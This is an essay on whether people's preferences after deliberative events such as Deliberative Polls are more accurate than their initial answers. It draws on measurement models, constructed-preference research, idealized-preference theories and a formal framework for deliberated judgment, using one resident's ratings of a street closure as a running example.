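# Whether preferences revised after group deliberation are more accurate than those stated beforehand

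## Two answers from the same person

Since the 1990s, researchers and public bodies have gathered ordinary people to discuss a public question and surveyed them before and after. Many participants give a different answer the second time. Supporters of deliberative democracy, the view that public decisions need reasoned discussion as well as votes, tend to treat the second answer as the better guide to what people want. Sceptics point out that a group can pressure its members as well as inform them. The dispute is about what makes one stated preference more accurate than another, and what happened to participants between the two surveys.

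Suppose a council plans to close a residential street to cars, and a woman who lives there rates the plan 7 out of 10 in a survey. A few weeks later she spends a weekend with a couple of hundred other people from the city, reading a briefing, talking in a small group and listening to a traffic engineer and a shopkeeper disagree. On Sunday afternoon she answers the same question again and writes 4. The council now has to decide which of her two ratings it should record.

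She knew more by Sunday, which is why most people would first pick the 4, but she had also spent hours among people with opinions of their own, some of them more fluent than she is. And if we prefer the 4 only because it came later, we would have to prefer a third answer next month to the 4. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, a review by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, reports that at least a fifth of the people at a Danish event in 2000 on joining the euro changed their minds more than once during the deliberation. Their final recorded answers depended partly on when the organisers handed out the last questionnaire.

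The 7 she gave before deliberating also has merits. It is the view she would have voted on, and it is probably closer to what her neighbours think, since they did not take part in the deliberation.

### What the words mean

Her 7 is her initial preference, stated before any briefing or discussion, and her 4 is her revised preference. Anyone who calls the 4 more accurate is comparing both ratings with a third, her considered preference, which is the rating she would give after adequate information and reflection. The weekend brought her closer to that rating if it is below 5.5 and took her further away if it is above. Nobody can observe the third rating, which causes most of the difficulty. It may not even be well defined, because philosophers disagree about which improved conditions would determine such an "idealized" preference, and psychologists find that people sometimes construct a preference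 on the spot rather than report a settled one.

Here, a preference is a ranking or rating of options, such as street closed over street open, or 7 out of 10. A value is something a person cares about that gives her a reason to rank or rate them that way, such as quiet, the safety of children, or being able to drive her father to the door. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) draws a similar distinction between surface-level and fundamental preferences. List's example is a person who switches between favoring coal and favoring nuclear power after learning how each affects the environment, but still prefers a clean environment to a polluted one. In the standard theory of rational choice, only surface-level preferences can change, and only in response to new information. List thinks real people's fundamental preferences can also change, because discussion can draw their attention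 to a consideration they had never seen as relevant, such as a policy's effect on strangers.

So a drop from 7 to 4 does not show that the resident's values changed. She may care about the same things as before but have learned that the plan serves them badly.

Group deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons about a shared question, usually with balanced information and a moderator. *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll* (Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "deliberation" to its root, "weighing". List defines deliberation as a procedure designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion, and he distinguishes this procedure from how participants behave. A council can therefore guarantee the resident a moderator and a fair briefing, but not that she or anyone else will weigh the reasons they hear.

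Private reflection is thinking a question through alone, with or without new information. It also happens during group events, which makes its effects hard to separate from those of discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, when much of the thinking was private, than during the formal discussion. One jury on one issue cannot establish a general rule, but it does show that changing one's mind at a deliberative event is not the same as changing it because of deliberation with others.

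The survey question is also ambiguous. "How do you rate the plan?" could be asking how much the resident wants the plan for herself or how good she judges it would be for the city. List notes that most social choice theorists, who study how votes and preferences combine into collective decisions, read preferences as desires or tastes. He also describes a model by Perote-Peña and Piggins in which each person's ranking expresses a belief about how good the options are for the group, and there is a true ranking that people can get right or wrong. If the resident is reporting such a belief, she can be mistaken, just as she could be about the number of cars on the street. If she is reporting what she wants, any standard for the accuracy of her answer has to come somehow from her.

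### How a Deliberative Poll works

Much of the before-and-after evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, a design that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, held in Manchester in April 1994 on what to do about crime. The design has the following steps, shown with the Manchester figures.

1. The organisers draw a random sample and survey it. Interviewers in Britain questioned 869 registered voters, 74 per cent of those they approached. The questionnaire held 49 items on crime policy, most of them on five-point scales.
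2. They invite the same people to a weekend event. The offer included a hotel, expenses and £50, and 301 people came.
3. Before the event, they send each participant a briefing booklet that sets out the main proposals with the arguments for and against.
4. At the event, they assign people at random to groups of between ten and twenty, each with a trained moderator whose job includes seeing that competing arguments get a hearing. The Manchester groups met for five and a half hours, about half of the weekend's working time.
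5. The groups put questions to panels chosen for balance. The participants spent three hours with experts and two with members of parliament from the three main parties.
6. Everyone fills in the original questionnaire again. The answers are confidential, so nobody at the table sees what her neighbour writes.

According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run the procedure more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Opinions can shift a lot during deliberation. At a London event in 2010, support for making politicians and officials fully disclose their communications with lobbyists fell from 89 to 59 per cent. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent. Statistical tests can rule out sampling error as the cause of such shifts, but they can't show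 whether the people who changed their minds ended up closer to the views they would hold on reflection.

The gap between the two surveys also does not isolate the effect of the discussion. Luskin and his co-authors acknowledge that the "treatment" in their experiment is everything that happens between recruitment and the last questionnaire. Participants who know that they will soon question a politician on television start following the news and talking to their families weeks ahead, and at the event they keep arguing in corridors and bars. *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) describes a partial remedy, an extra questionnaire on arrival. The change from that questionnaire to the last one measures the effect of the weekend alone, while the change from the first survey to the last measures the effect of the whole experience. If the resident had already dropped to 5 by Friday evening,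 only one point of her three-point change would have come from the weekend.

The Manchester event also had no randomly assigned control group of people who answered the same surveys at the same times without deliberating. For several later polls, the organisers telephoned a separate random sample at about the time of the final questionnaire. Luskin and colleagues regard such a sample as close to a true control group.

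Another format, the citizens' jury, is smaller and often longer. Organisers use quotas to pick typically 12 or 18 people, who deliberate for several days or even weeks. Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, objects that so few people cannot support a claim to represent the public. That is a fair objection to using a jury as a poll, but it matters less for studying how an individual's preference changes. For that purpose, the greater obstacle is that juries usually produce a joint recommendation, so researchers have to survey the jurors separately to learn each one's revised preference.

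In a valuation workshop, a small group discusses a public good such as a wetland, and the participants then state their preference as the sum they would pay for it. Eight Deliberative Polls on electricity supply in Texas between 1996 and 1998 asked a similar question. Fishkin reports that the share of participants willing to pay at least a dollar more a month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent on average. Participants did not have to pay anything when they gave this answer, although the state's utility commission later made customers in some districts pay an extra 25 cents a month.

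### The case for the later answer, and the case against it

Fishkin starts from the premise that people put little thought into many survey answers. One vote among millions hardly ever decides anything, so most people have no strong reason to study an issue, and they answer pollsters off the "top of the head". Some even give opinions on things that don't exist. In surveys he cites by George Bishop and colleagues, large percentages of Americans gave a view on the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975". The Washington Post later repeated the exercise, telling half of its sample that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and the other half that the Republican Congress did, and respondents used the name they were given as a cue for their answers.

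Fishkin calls opinion of this kind "raw". He calls opinion "refined" when people have tested it against a wide range of opposing views, sincere arguments and reasonably accurate information. In a 2009 book that Involve quotes at length, he proposes "a kind of deliberative discount" on raw opinion. The resident's 7 still counts, because she really holds that view, but the discount gives the council reason to take it less seriously than a view she has examined.

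Fishkin would stop discounting her answer whether or not she changed her mind. If she had still answered 7 when she went home on Sunday, he would give that answer more weight than her first 7, because she would have kept it after hearing the arguments against it. On this point, he avoids a criticism sometimes made of deliberation's defenders, that they treat every change of mind as progress.

Fishkin's best examples are those in which the initial preference seems to have rested on a factual mistake. At a national American event in 2003, participants arrived thinking that the government should cut or abolish foreign aid. Only 18 per cent knew or guessed that aid took up 1 per cent or less of the federal budget. By the end, 64 per cent had the figure right, and a majority wanted to spend more. The later answer seems a better guide to what those people wanted. But these are group figures, and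 the fact that they changed together does not prove that learning the budget share changed people's views on spending. Fishkin's wider evidence, that becoming informed predicts changes in attitude, is stronger but also correlational.

The discount also depends on the quality of the process behind a view, because it rates the view by that process. Fishkin ties it to "well-constituted" events. Stanford University's description of the method goes much further, presenting the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach with more information and engagement. That is a prediction about what people would think, and even a correct prediction would leave open whether they would think it for reasons of their own. Fishkin has directed or advised every Deliberative Poll in Stanford's count and owns the trademark, so his and Stanford's claims about the method call for some caution.

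Sceptics answer that group discussion can distort a person's views in ways that answering a survey alone does not. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) points to group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned. He also warns that members of low-status groups often keep quiet in mixed company, so high-status members dominate the discussion. A participant may then hear a lopsided set of reasons, or want other people's approval, and sincerely report the resulting opinion as her own. Involve concedes in its review that people may change their opinions because of pressure to conform rather than better arguments.

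Sunstein holds that the value of deliberation depends on the process and on who takes part, and he wants group members to hear arguments they are not already inclined to accept. Organizers try to provide this exposure through random assignment, moderators and opposing experts. The two camps therefore agree more than they seem to, and neither would trust the revised preferences of a dozen like-minded people with no opponent in the room. They still disagree about how much distortion remains in a well-run event. A confidential final questionnaire does not settle this, because it spares the resident from announcing a 4 that she does not believe but cannot undo any influence the group has already had on her beliefs.

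### What could have moved her from 7 to 4

List sorts the effects of deliberation on opinion into four kinds. People gain information, notice implications and inconsistencies in what they already think, reflect on which reasons are relevant, and come to relate to others in a social situation. Differences between two surveys can also come from repetition or from a change in how the person reads the question. Whether the resident's second answer is more accurate than her first depends on which of these causes produced the change, and more than one may have contributed.

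- Being asked again. She might have written 5 or 8 a month later without going anywhere. Luskin and his co-authors recall the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that answers to the same question two years apart looked roughly as though a few people had fixed views and many more were answering at random.
- Information. The briefing told her that the closure would send the traffic past a primary school, which she had not known.
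- Private reflection. On the train on Friday she thought about her father, who cannot walk far, and saw that she had rated the plan without him in mind.
- Argument. Someone in her group asked why her reasons for closing this street did not apply to every street nearby, and she had no good reply.
- Social pressure. Most of the people at her table disliked the plan. She moved toward them because they disliked it, whatever their reasons were.
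- A shift in the question. In the first survey she rated the plan as a person who would enjoy a quiet street. By Sunday, after two days of talk about the whole city, she was rating it as a policy for everyone. Both numbers could then be accurate, the 7 about what she wants and the 4 about what she thinks the council should do.

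## What accuracy could mean for a preference

A thermometer can be wrong because the patient has a temperature before anyone takes it. On the simplest view of preferences, surveys work the same way. The resident already has a settled preference about the street, and each rating she gives is that preference plus some error. The more accurate rating is the one with the smaller error. With p for the settled preference, her two answers look like this:

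7 = p + e₁

4 = p + e₂

Subtracting one line from the other cancels p and gives e₁ − e₂ = 3. Her change of three points shows only that the two errors differ by three points. If p is 4, her first rating was far off, and if p is 7, the weekend made her rating less accurate. p may also have changed over the weekend, in which case both ratings could be exact.

Deliberation can also make ratings less scattered but less accurate. The average squared error of a measurement is its variance, which comes from random scatter, plus the square of its bias, which is a consistent error in one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that initial ratings scatter around people's settled preferences with a standard deviation of 2 points and no bias. Their average squared error is 4. If the weekend halves the scatter to 1 point but the group also pulls everyone's ratings down by 1.5 points, the average squared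 error of the revised ratings is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so they are still more accurate. If the group pulls ratings down by 2 points instead, the figure is 5 and the initial ratings are more accurate.

Researchers often take this picture for granted. In *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care*, McKie, Shrimpton and colleagues (2009) held six group discussions with 41 Australians to "elicit underlying values rather than unreflective preferences". The participants debated whether patients who are cheap to treat should come before equally ill patients who are expensive to treat. They then divided an imaginary hospital budget of $12 million between patients costing $20,000 each and patients costing $40,000 each. Spending everything on the cheaper patients would have treated 600 people, the most possible, but only three participants chose this. Those who kept some money for the expensive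 patients spoke of fairness and of giving everyone a chance. Perhaps that concern lay beneath their first reactions all along. But McKie and colleagues also noticed opinions shifting during the discussions, as one would expect if people were making up their minds for the first time.

### When there may be nothing to report

In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of experiments on choice, Slovic says he thinks people construct many of their preferences as they answer questions about them. He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third thinks they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic agrees with the third umpire when it comes to these preferences.

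Much of Paul Slovic's evidence comes from gambles. In a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, players compared two bets. One offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The other, a long shot, offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Of the players who had chosen the bet they were more likely to win, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher.

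Choosing and pricing ought to reveal the same preference, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale should show the same object to be heavier. Slovic attributes the mismatch to attention: people think about the sums of money when asked for a price, and more about the odds when asked to choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but they still found the mismatch after controlling for thirteen possible flaws in the original experiments.

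The same thing happens with public policy. In a study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 67 per cent of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent favoured the programme that saved more lives.

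The measurement view can accommodate these results by adding a term for the method, so that choosing and pricing have different biases but both still reflect a true preference, p. The experiments cannot refute this, but using the model requires a reason to think one method is less biased than the other, which the experiments do not provide. Slovic and his colleagues traced most reversals to people "overpricing" the long shot, but added that this label does not make choice the true preference. Later experimenters eliminated reversals by using markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The players learned to answer consistently, but it is hard to say whether they discovered a preference or settled on one.

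Slovic's claim is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and environmental policies. A lifelong tea drinker does not construct her preference for tea every time someone offers her a cup. Public consultation, however, tends to involve unfamiliar options. *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997), a progress report on research for the US Environmental Protection Agency, starts from the growing demand for thoughtful public input into environmental decisions.

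If a preference did not exist before the question, measuring it means helping to construct it. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call this architecture, the building of a set of values, as opposed to archaeology, the uncovering of values that already exist. The image goes back to *Valuing Environmental Resources*, in which Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted survey designers to think of themselves as architects. On this view, a moderator who says she is only helping people discover what they think has misdescribed her job. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic discusses, similarly argues that a doctor who explains the options when seeking informed consent is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient.

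"More accurate" can still mean something here. Payne and colleagues propose a "building code" for avoiding faults in how people construct preferences, and the code would depend on what the valuation is for. If the council wants to predict how the resident would vote next week without further discussion, the 7 may well be the more accurate number. If it wants to design a policy around her view, it should care about how she arrived at the number. Slovic writes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome," and wants that process to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness.

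This standard is weaker than it looks because different preferences can meet it. Slovic accepts that very different justifications can be equally legitimate if people derive them thoughtfully. The resident could therefore construct a 7 one weekend and a 4 another, and neither would be faulty.

A middle position seems more plausible for a question like hers. She may have had no rating of this plan before the interviewer asked, but she already cared about quiet, children's safety and her father. List calls such concerns fundamental preferences, and a constructed rating can fit them well or badly. If she writes 7 without noticing that her father could no longer reach the door by car, the rating fits badly, even though she had no earlier rating to misreport.

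### What she would want if she knew more

Many philosophers have proposed that the target is what she would want if she were well informed and reasoning well, even if she does not have that preference yet. Her considered preference is a modest version of this. The more demanding versions come from theories of what is good for a person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea from John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick to Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton. People often want things because they are mistaken about them, which makes the idea attractive. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible.

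Brandt tests desires by asking which would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind. Rawls judges a person's good by the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on what carrying it out would involve. He uses a separate notion, the considered judgment, for questions of justice. It excludes judgments that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The resident lives on the street and has a stake in the plan for it, so this rule would exclude both her first judgment of the plan's fairness and her judgment on Sunday.

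On Railton's account, as Zhuang (2025) reconstructs it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if a fully informed and fully rational version of her, acting as an advisor, would want her actual self to want it. In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. The account separates the two Lonnies because what informed people want for themselves can be useless as advice. For example, a fully informed resident would not want to read the briefing booklet, but she would want her actual self to read it.

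Railton also thinks that trial and error can lead people to such interests. Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids, feels better and comes to want them when he is ill. A deliberative weekend offers very little of this learning. The resident hears predictions about the closed street but does not live on it for a year to test them.

To count the 4 as more accurate because it is closer to an idealized preference, one has to accept something like the following.

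1. There is a standpoint from which the resident would grasp what each option would really be like.
2. From there, she would give one answer.
3. That answer has authority for her as she is now.
4. It has authority because she would want it, and not because it matches some independent fact about what is good.

Critics have attacked each of these.

### Whether there is one informed answer

Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could experience all her possible first kisses as first kisses, because after several she would no longer be a person who had never kissed anyone. Connie Rosati makes a related argument, described in Norlin's 1995 review of her paper. Someone who picks licorice ice cream over peach has the same tastes afterwards. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to have, and each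 life takes a certain sort of person to appreciate it fully. Rosati thinks an advisor who appreciated both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument threatens only accounts in which the advisor knows everything about the options. Even Rosati might accept an account that required a person to know all she is capable of knowing. I think this reply is enough for most questions a council would put to the public, because the resident has to understand what one street would be like with and without cars, rather than survey possible lives. A small version of the first-kiss problem remains, because after ten quiet years she could not easily recall how the noise felt when she was used to it.

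Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, deliberately makes a similar retreat. He separates people's actual preferences from their ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, and from their informed preferences, which require only accurate information and considered judgment about the options at hand. He rejects the ideal version as untenable and defends the informed one. His conditions of information and consistency both come in degrees, and how much a person needs to know can vary with the choice she faces.

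It's much harder to show that more information would lead to a single answer. Suppose the resident hears first from the shopkeeper, who is afraid of losing customers, and then from the engineer. She may treat the engineer's figures as details. If she hears from the engineer first, she may think the shopkeeper is pleading for his own business. She hears everything either way, but her early impressions affect how she interprets the later speakers, so the two routes may not end at the same rating. A philosopher could stipulate the proper route, but if he favours one that cultivates empathy over one that cultivates detachment, he has already taken a view about what should matter to her. Letting her choose the route doesn't help if she is torn about that too, and letting her idealized self choose is circular, because the route determines who that self is. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer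 Yudkowsky's proposal for giving an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and thought faster, has the same problem.

I think the best response is to accept a range. Fumagalli describes an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, who count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with how the options are presented, they leave the comparison open unless they can show that one of the choices resulted from a mistake. They can also set upper and lower bounds on what she would pay for something instead of naming one exact sum.

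The same idea works for ratings. If every reasonable way of informing the resident led her to a rating between 3 and 5, there would be no single correct number, but her rating of 4 would be more accurate than her 7 because it would be closer to every candidate. If the range ran from 3 to 8, neither of her ratings would be more accurate than the other. The idealizing account therefore needs only enough agreement among her possible informed selves to put all their ratings on the same side of 5.5, the midpoint between 4 and 7.

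### Why she should listen to her informed self

Don Loeb doubts that a fully informed counterpart would have any authority. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, he objects that the counterpart would be so different from the actual person that its motives, even those on her behalf, hardly seem relevant to her good. Rosati, in Norlin's summary, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her counterpart needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If the woman herself has none, the counterpart's wishes may not move her, just as a chocolate-hater has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

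Zhuang gives a recent version in which David is miserable in a foreign country and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. An informed David might become a music lover and want the real David to go. But if the real David has no feeling for music now, Zhuang finds it counterintuitive to call the festival good for him.

Sobel has a good reply to cases like this. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, then it suits him, even if he does not want it yet. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and someone would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires she might form from the answers felt alien to her. Similarly, David may not yet have heard music he would like.

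The reply works less well for Rosati's woman, because her advisor differs from her in character as well as in knowledge. The same distinction applies to the resident. When she learns that the closure would send traffic past a primary school, the fact matters to her because she already cared about children, so she has good reason to listen to the self who knows it. But if two days among committed cyclists turned her into someone who thinks private cars are shameful, her earlier self could fairly ask why she should take advice from that person.

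Fumagalli defends the conditions he imposes partly on empirical grounds. He cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were willing to revise them once they saw the circle. This helps support the authority of the conditions, since these people accepted the standard by which they were correcting themselves. He also argues that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to serve people's welfare better than satisfying ill-informed ones. This is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, because it suggests that welfare is something separate which satisfying those preferences serves.

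### Enoch's question

David Enoch builds a general argument from that awkwardness in "Why Idealize?", a 2005 paper that Sobel quotes at length. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to clean your watch and charge its batteries, because there is a correct time and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. But if the watch's reading determined what time it was, there would be no reason to charge the batteries, since whatever the watch read would be right.

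Subjectivists about a person's good hold that her desires make things good for her. Enoch argues that her desires are therefore like the second watch, so subjectivists can't appeal to the natural reason for improving them. They can reply that informed desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but Enoch considers it ad hoc to patch a theory just to get the right verdicts. Subjectivists must then either rely on actual desires, which give verdicts that hardly anyone accepts, or admit that informed desires track something. In the street example, if the resident's own attitudes settle what is good for her, it is unclear what was wrong with the attitude behind the 7.

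Sobel answers that the idealization does have a fact to get right, an ordinary fact about the option. In a careful ice cream test, people cleanse their palates and the order of the flavours varies, so that toothpaste does not spoil the first spoonful. The tester wants each taster to respond to the ice cream as it is, and she can want this without believing in a correct favourite flavour that exists apart from what people like. Similarly, a desire based on false information is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person wrongly imagines it. If the resident gave her 7 believing that the closure would make the traffic disappear, she was rating a plan that nobody had proposed.

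This seems right to me, and it gives the idealizer a clear reason to trust a rating more when it is based on better information. Enoch concedes that his argument does not apply to subjectivists who admit to revising our ordinary idea of value, as Railton and Brandt do. But Sobel's answer justifies less than defenders of deliberation usually want. It supports correcting her picture of the plan, but it supports making her views more consistent, more impartial or better able to survive an opponent's counter-arguments only if doing so also gives her a truer picture. Sobel mentions another rationale, that a person whose desires are informed by the facts is more rational, but sets it aside.

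Donald Hubin's approach, which Sobel also describes, assumes even less. It takes a person's actual intrinsic desires as given and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. Most questions in a Deliberative Poll are about policies, which people usually want for their effects. If the resident wants quiet and safety for children, the council can ask which rating of the plan serves those wants without imagining an idealized version of her.

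### Facts that do not depend on her

A moral realist can accept Enoch's argument and still use the watch analogy. Realists think that some things are good or right regardless of what anyone wants, or would want under ideal conditions. If so, the resident's rating of the plan is a judgment that can be true or false, and good deliberation improves it as a charged battery improves a watch. The equation from the start of this section then applies, with the plan's actual merit in place of p.

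Realism gives "accuracy" its most straightforward meaning, but it implies that a foreign visitor who understood a council's plan better than a resident could report a more accurate "preference" about it. That is strange if the council asked what the resident wants. Realists also have to explain how a weekend of discussion leads people toward moral facts. Agreement at the end would be some evidence that it does if the participants had reached it separately, but after two days of talking they may agree because they influenced each other.

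Fumagalli finds a milder position about welfare in work by Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who treat people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, provided that they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Deliberation probably makes the resident a better judge. But if by Sunday she is thinking about the whole city, she is no longer trying to benefit herself, and the 4 could be worse evidence about her own welfare than the 7 was.

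### Preferences that have adjusted to circumstances

People sometimes want less because they have had little. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference and compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. Someone who has long been deprived may report that she is content, and a government that relies on her report will conclude that she needs no help.

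A neighbour of the resident's might have slept badly beside traffic for thirty years and rate the plan 2 because he no longer thinks of quiet as something a person like him could have. He would give the same rating next month, so it isn't a random error. It may not rest on a factual error either, since he knows how loud the street is and could pass any test on the briefing booklet. Adaptive preferences like his are a reason to distrust initial answers, but also a reason to doubt that information will correct them. Nussbaum concludes that people should be able to do and be certain things whether or not they ask for them, a standard that no longer comes from preferences.

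Discussion might help the neighbour more than a booklet would, because he could meet people from a street that has already closed to cars and start to see a quiet bedroom as a real possibility. But discussion can also produce adaptation. If the moderator lets slip that the council has more or less decided, participants may talk themselves into liking the outcome. Elster's test is whether a preference reverts when the options change back. If the resident's low opinion of the plan would vanish once the plan became likely again, she had only adapted to its being unlikely, but if it would stay, she had probably learned something about the plan.

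### What follows for the 7 and the 4

The accounts disagree about which facts the council would have to know.

| If accuracy means closeness to | The 4 is better if | The 7 is better if |
|---|---|---|
| a preference she already had | the weekend removed more error than it added | the group pulled her away from what she wanted all along |
| a soundly constructed preference | she gave the 7 offhand and worked out the 4 from what she cares about | the weekend pushed her toward an answer and she had thought the 7 through |
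| what she would want if informed | the facts she learned matter to her and further facts would leave her below 5.5 | the briefing was one-sided and the missing facts would bring her back up |
| the plan's real merit | the plan is worse than she first judged | it is nearly as good as she first judged, whatever she now wants |

None of these accounts lets the council tell from the ratings alone whether the revised preferences are more accurate. I find the idealizing account the most useful of the four for questions about what people want. On that account, the resident's 4 shows what she wanted after that particular weekend and is at best evidence of what she would want if informed. The organisers chose which facts she learned, she had only a few hours to think about them, and ideal conditions would not include the social pressures of the event.

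The resident's first rating, the 7, is also evidence about her idealized preference. In the invented figures from earlier, the scatter was 2 points in the first survey and 1 point in the second. If both ratings are unbiased and independent estimates of her idealized preference, a statistician with no other information would weight each by the inverse of its variance. The 4 would get four times the weight of the 7, and the best estimate would be 4.6. If the group had pulled her rating down by 1.5 points, the statistician would first correct the 4 to 5.5, and the estimate would rise to 5.8, which is closer to the 7 than to the 4. With these figures, a pull of a little over one point is enough to bring the estimate closer to the 7, even though the revised ratings would still be more accurate on average across all participants.

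## Whether a preference survives counter-arguments

The council could put objections to the resident herself instead of estimating what an informed version of her would want. On this standard, a preference counts as considered if the person keeps it after hearing the arguments against it. She decides which objections are convincing, so nobody has to imagine an ideal observer or decide which facts should matter to her. But someone still has to specify which arguments she must hear and what counts as keeping the preference. Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, specify both for decision analysts, who advise people on difficult choices and want them to accept the reasoning behind the advice.

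### The parts of the model

- The topic, T, is the set of propositions on which the person wants to take a stand. For the resident, let it contain "I would rather have the street closed to cars" and "I would rather keep it open".
- S* is the set of arguments. An argument is anything that can support a proposition or undermine such support. S* can contain the arguments available around the time of the decision or, more ambitiously, every argument anyone could ever raise.
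- An argument supports a proposition if she thinks she should accept the proposition provided the argument holds. She need not think that it does hold.
- One argument trumps another if she thinks it makes the other ineffective. Only her opinion counts here, however bad a logician might find it.
- A perspective is whatever fixes her reactions at a given moment, including the other arguments she has in mind and her mood. One argument may therefore trump another in all her perspectives, in some of them or in none.

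An argument is decisive if nothing in S* trumps it in any perspective. A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it. It is untenable if every argument for it falls, in all perspectives, to some decisive argument. Her deliberated judgment, D, is the set of justifiable propositions:

D = {t in T : some decisive argument in S* supports t}

She may not hold this judgment yet, because she may never have heard the decisive argument. D can also contain two propositions that contradict each other. Cailloux and Meinard give the example of someone who trusts two weather forecasts equally when one predicts rain and the other does not, so that person's own standards do not settle which forecast to accept.

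Now suppose that S* holds four arguments about the street, along with the longer arguments she can build by combining them.

1. The street would be quiet. This supports closing it.
2. The cars would go past the primary school instead, and children's safety matters more than quiet. For her, this trumps argument 1.
3. The council will bar cars from the school's road when children arrive and leave. This trumps argument 2.
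4. Nobody could drive her father to the door any more, and he cannot walk far. This supports keeping the street open, and it trumps argument 1 because she would not give up his visits for quiet.

She starts with only argument 1 in mind and favours closure. The briefing gives her argument 2, which trumps argument 1. Argument 3 lets her build a longer argument, that the street would be quiet and the children safe, which argument 2 does not trump. Cailloux and Meinard call this reinstatement. But argument 4 trumps the longer argument too. If nothing trumps argument 4, it is decisive, so keeping the street open is justifiable and closing it is untenable. Her score of 4, unlike her 7, then fits her deliberated judgment.

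### Testing a claim by asking her

An analyst cannot observe any of this directly. When he asks the resident whether one argument trumps another, she answers from her current perspective, and he would need her answer from all of them. He can still test a claim about her. Suppose he claims that her deliberated judgment is to keep the street open, and that argument 4 is the reason. The claim passes if it meets these requirements:

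- She agrees that argument 4 counts in favour of keeping the street open.
- Whenever she thinks some objection trumps argument 4, he has a reply that she agrees trumps the objection.
- For every argument in favour of closing the street, he has a counter-argument that she agrees trumps it.

Cailloux and Meinard prove that a claim that passes correctly describes her deliberated judgment if four conditions hold. If she only sometimes thinks that one argument trumps another, a further argument must trump the first. Combined arguments like the one about quiet and safe children must be available to her. No argument may have infinitely many counter-arguments, and chains of arguments that trump one another must not be endless or circular.

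They admit that these conditions are "quite heroic". In their example, a politician wonders whether to promise more spending on biodiversity. Her analyst finds a survey suggesting that voters would approve, two objections to it and a reply to each objection. The analyst can reach a conclusion only by assuming that no argument he has missed would overturn these, and even a slightly reworded objection could do that. Their second theorem requires the conditions to hold only for a limited set of arguments. This set must cover the subject, meaning that any argument outside it either is defeated by one in the set or adds nothing to those already there.

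The hard part is showing that a set of arguments covers the topic. Cailloux and Meinard suggest that researchers could study how most people reason about it, or that the person could commit in advance to rules such as not changing her mind because of her mood. They had not yet tried the procedure on anyone.

### Showing people a conflict in their own choices

Decision theorists have tried a related test on real people, in which the counter-argument is that a choice conflicts with a principle the person accepts. For example, someone might ask the resident why her reasons for closing this street do not apply to every street nearby. The statistician Leonard Savage once reversed one of his own choices because of such a conflict and said that he had corrected an error. He granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be mistaken, but thought that "in a different, more subtle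 sense they can be".

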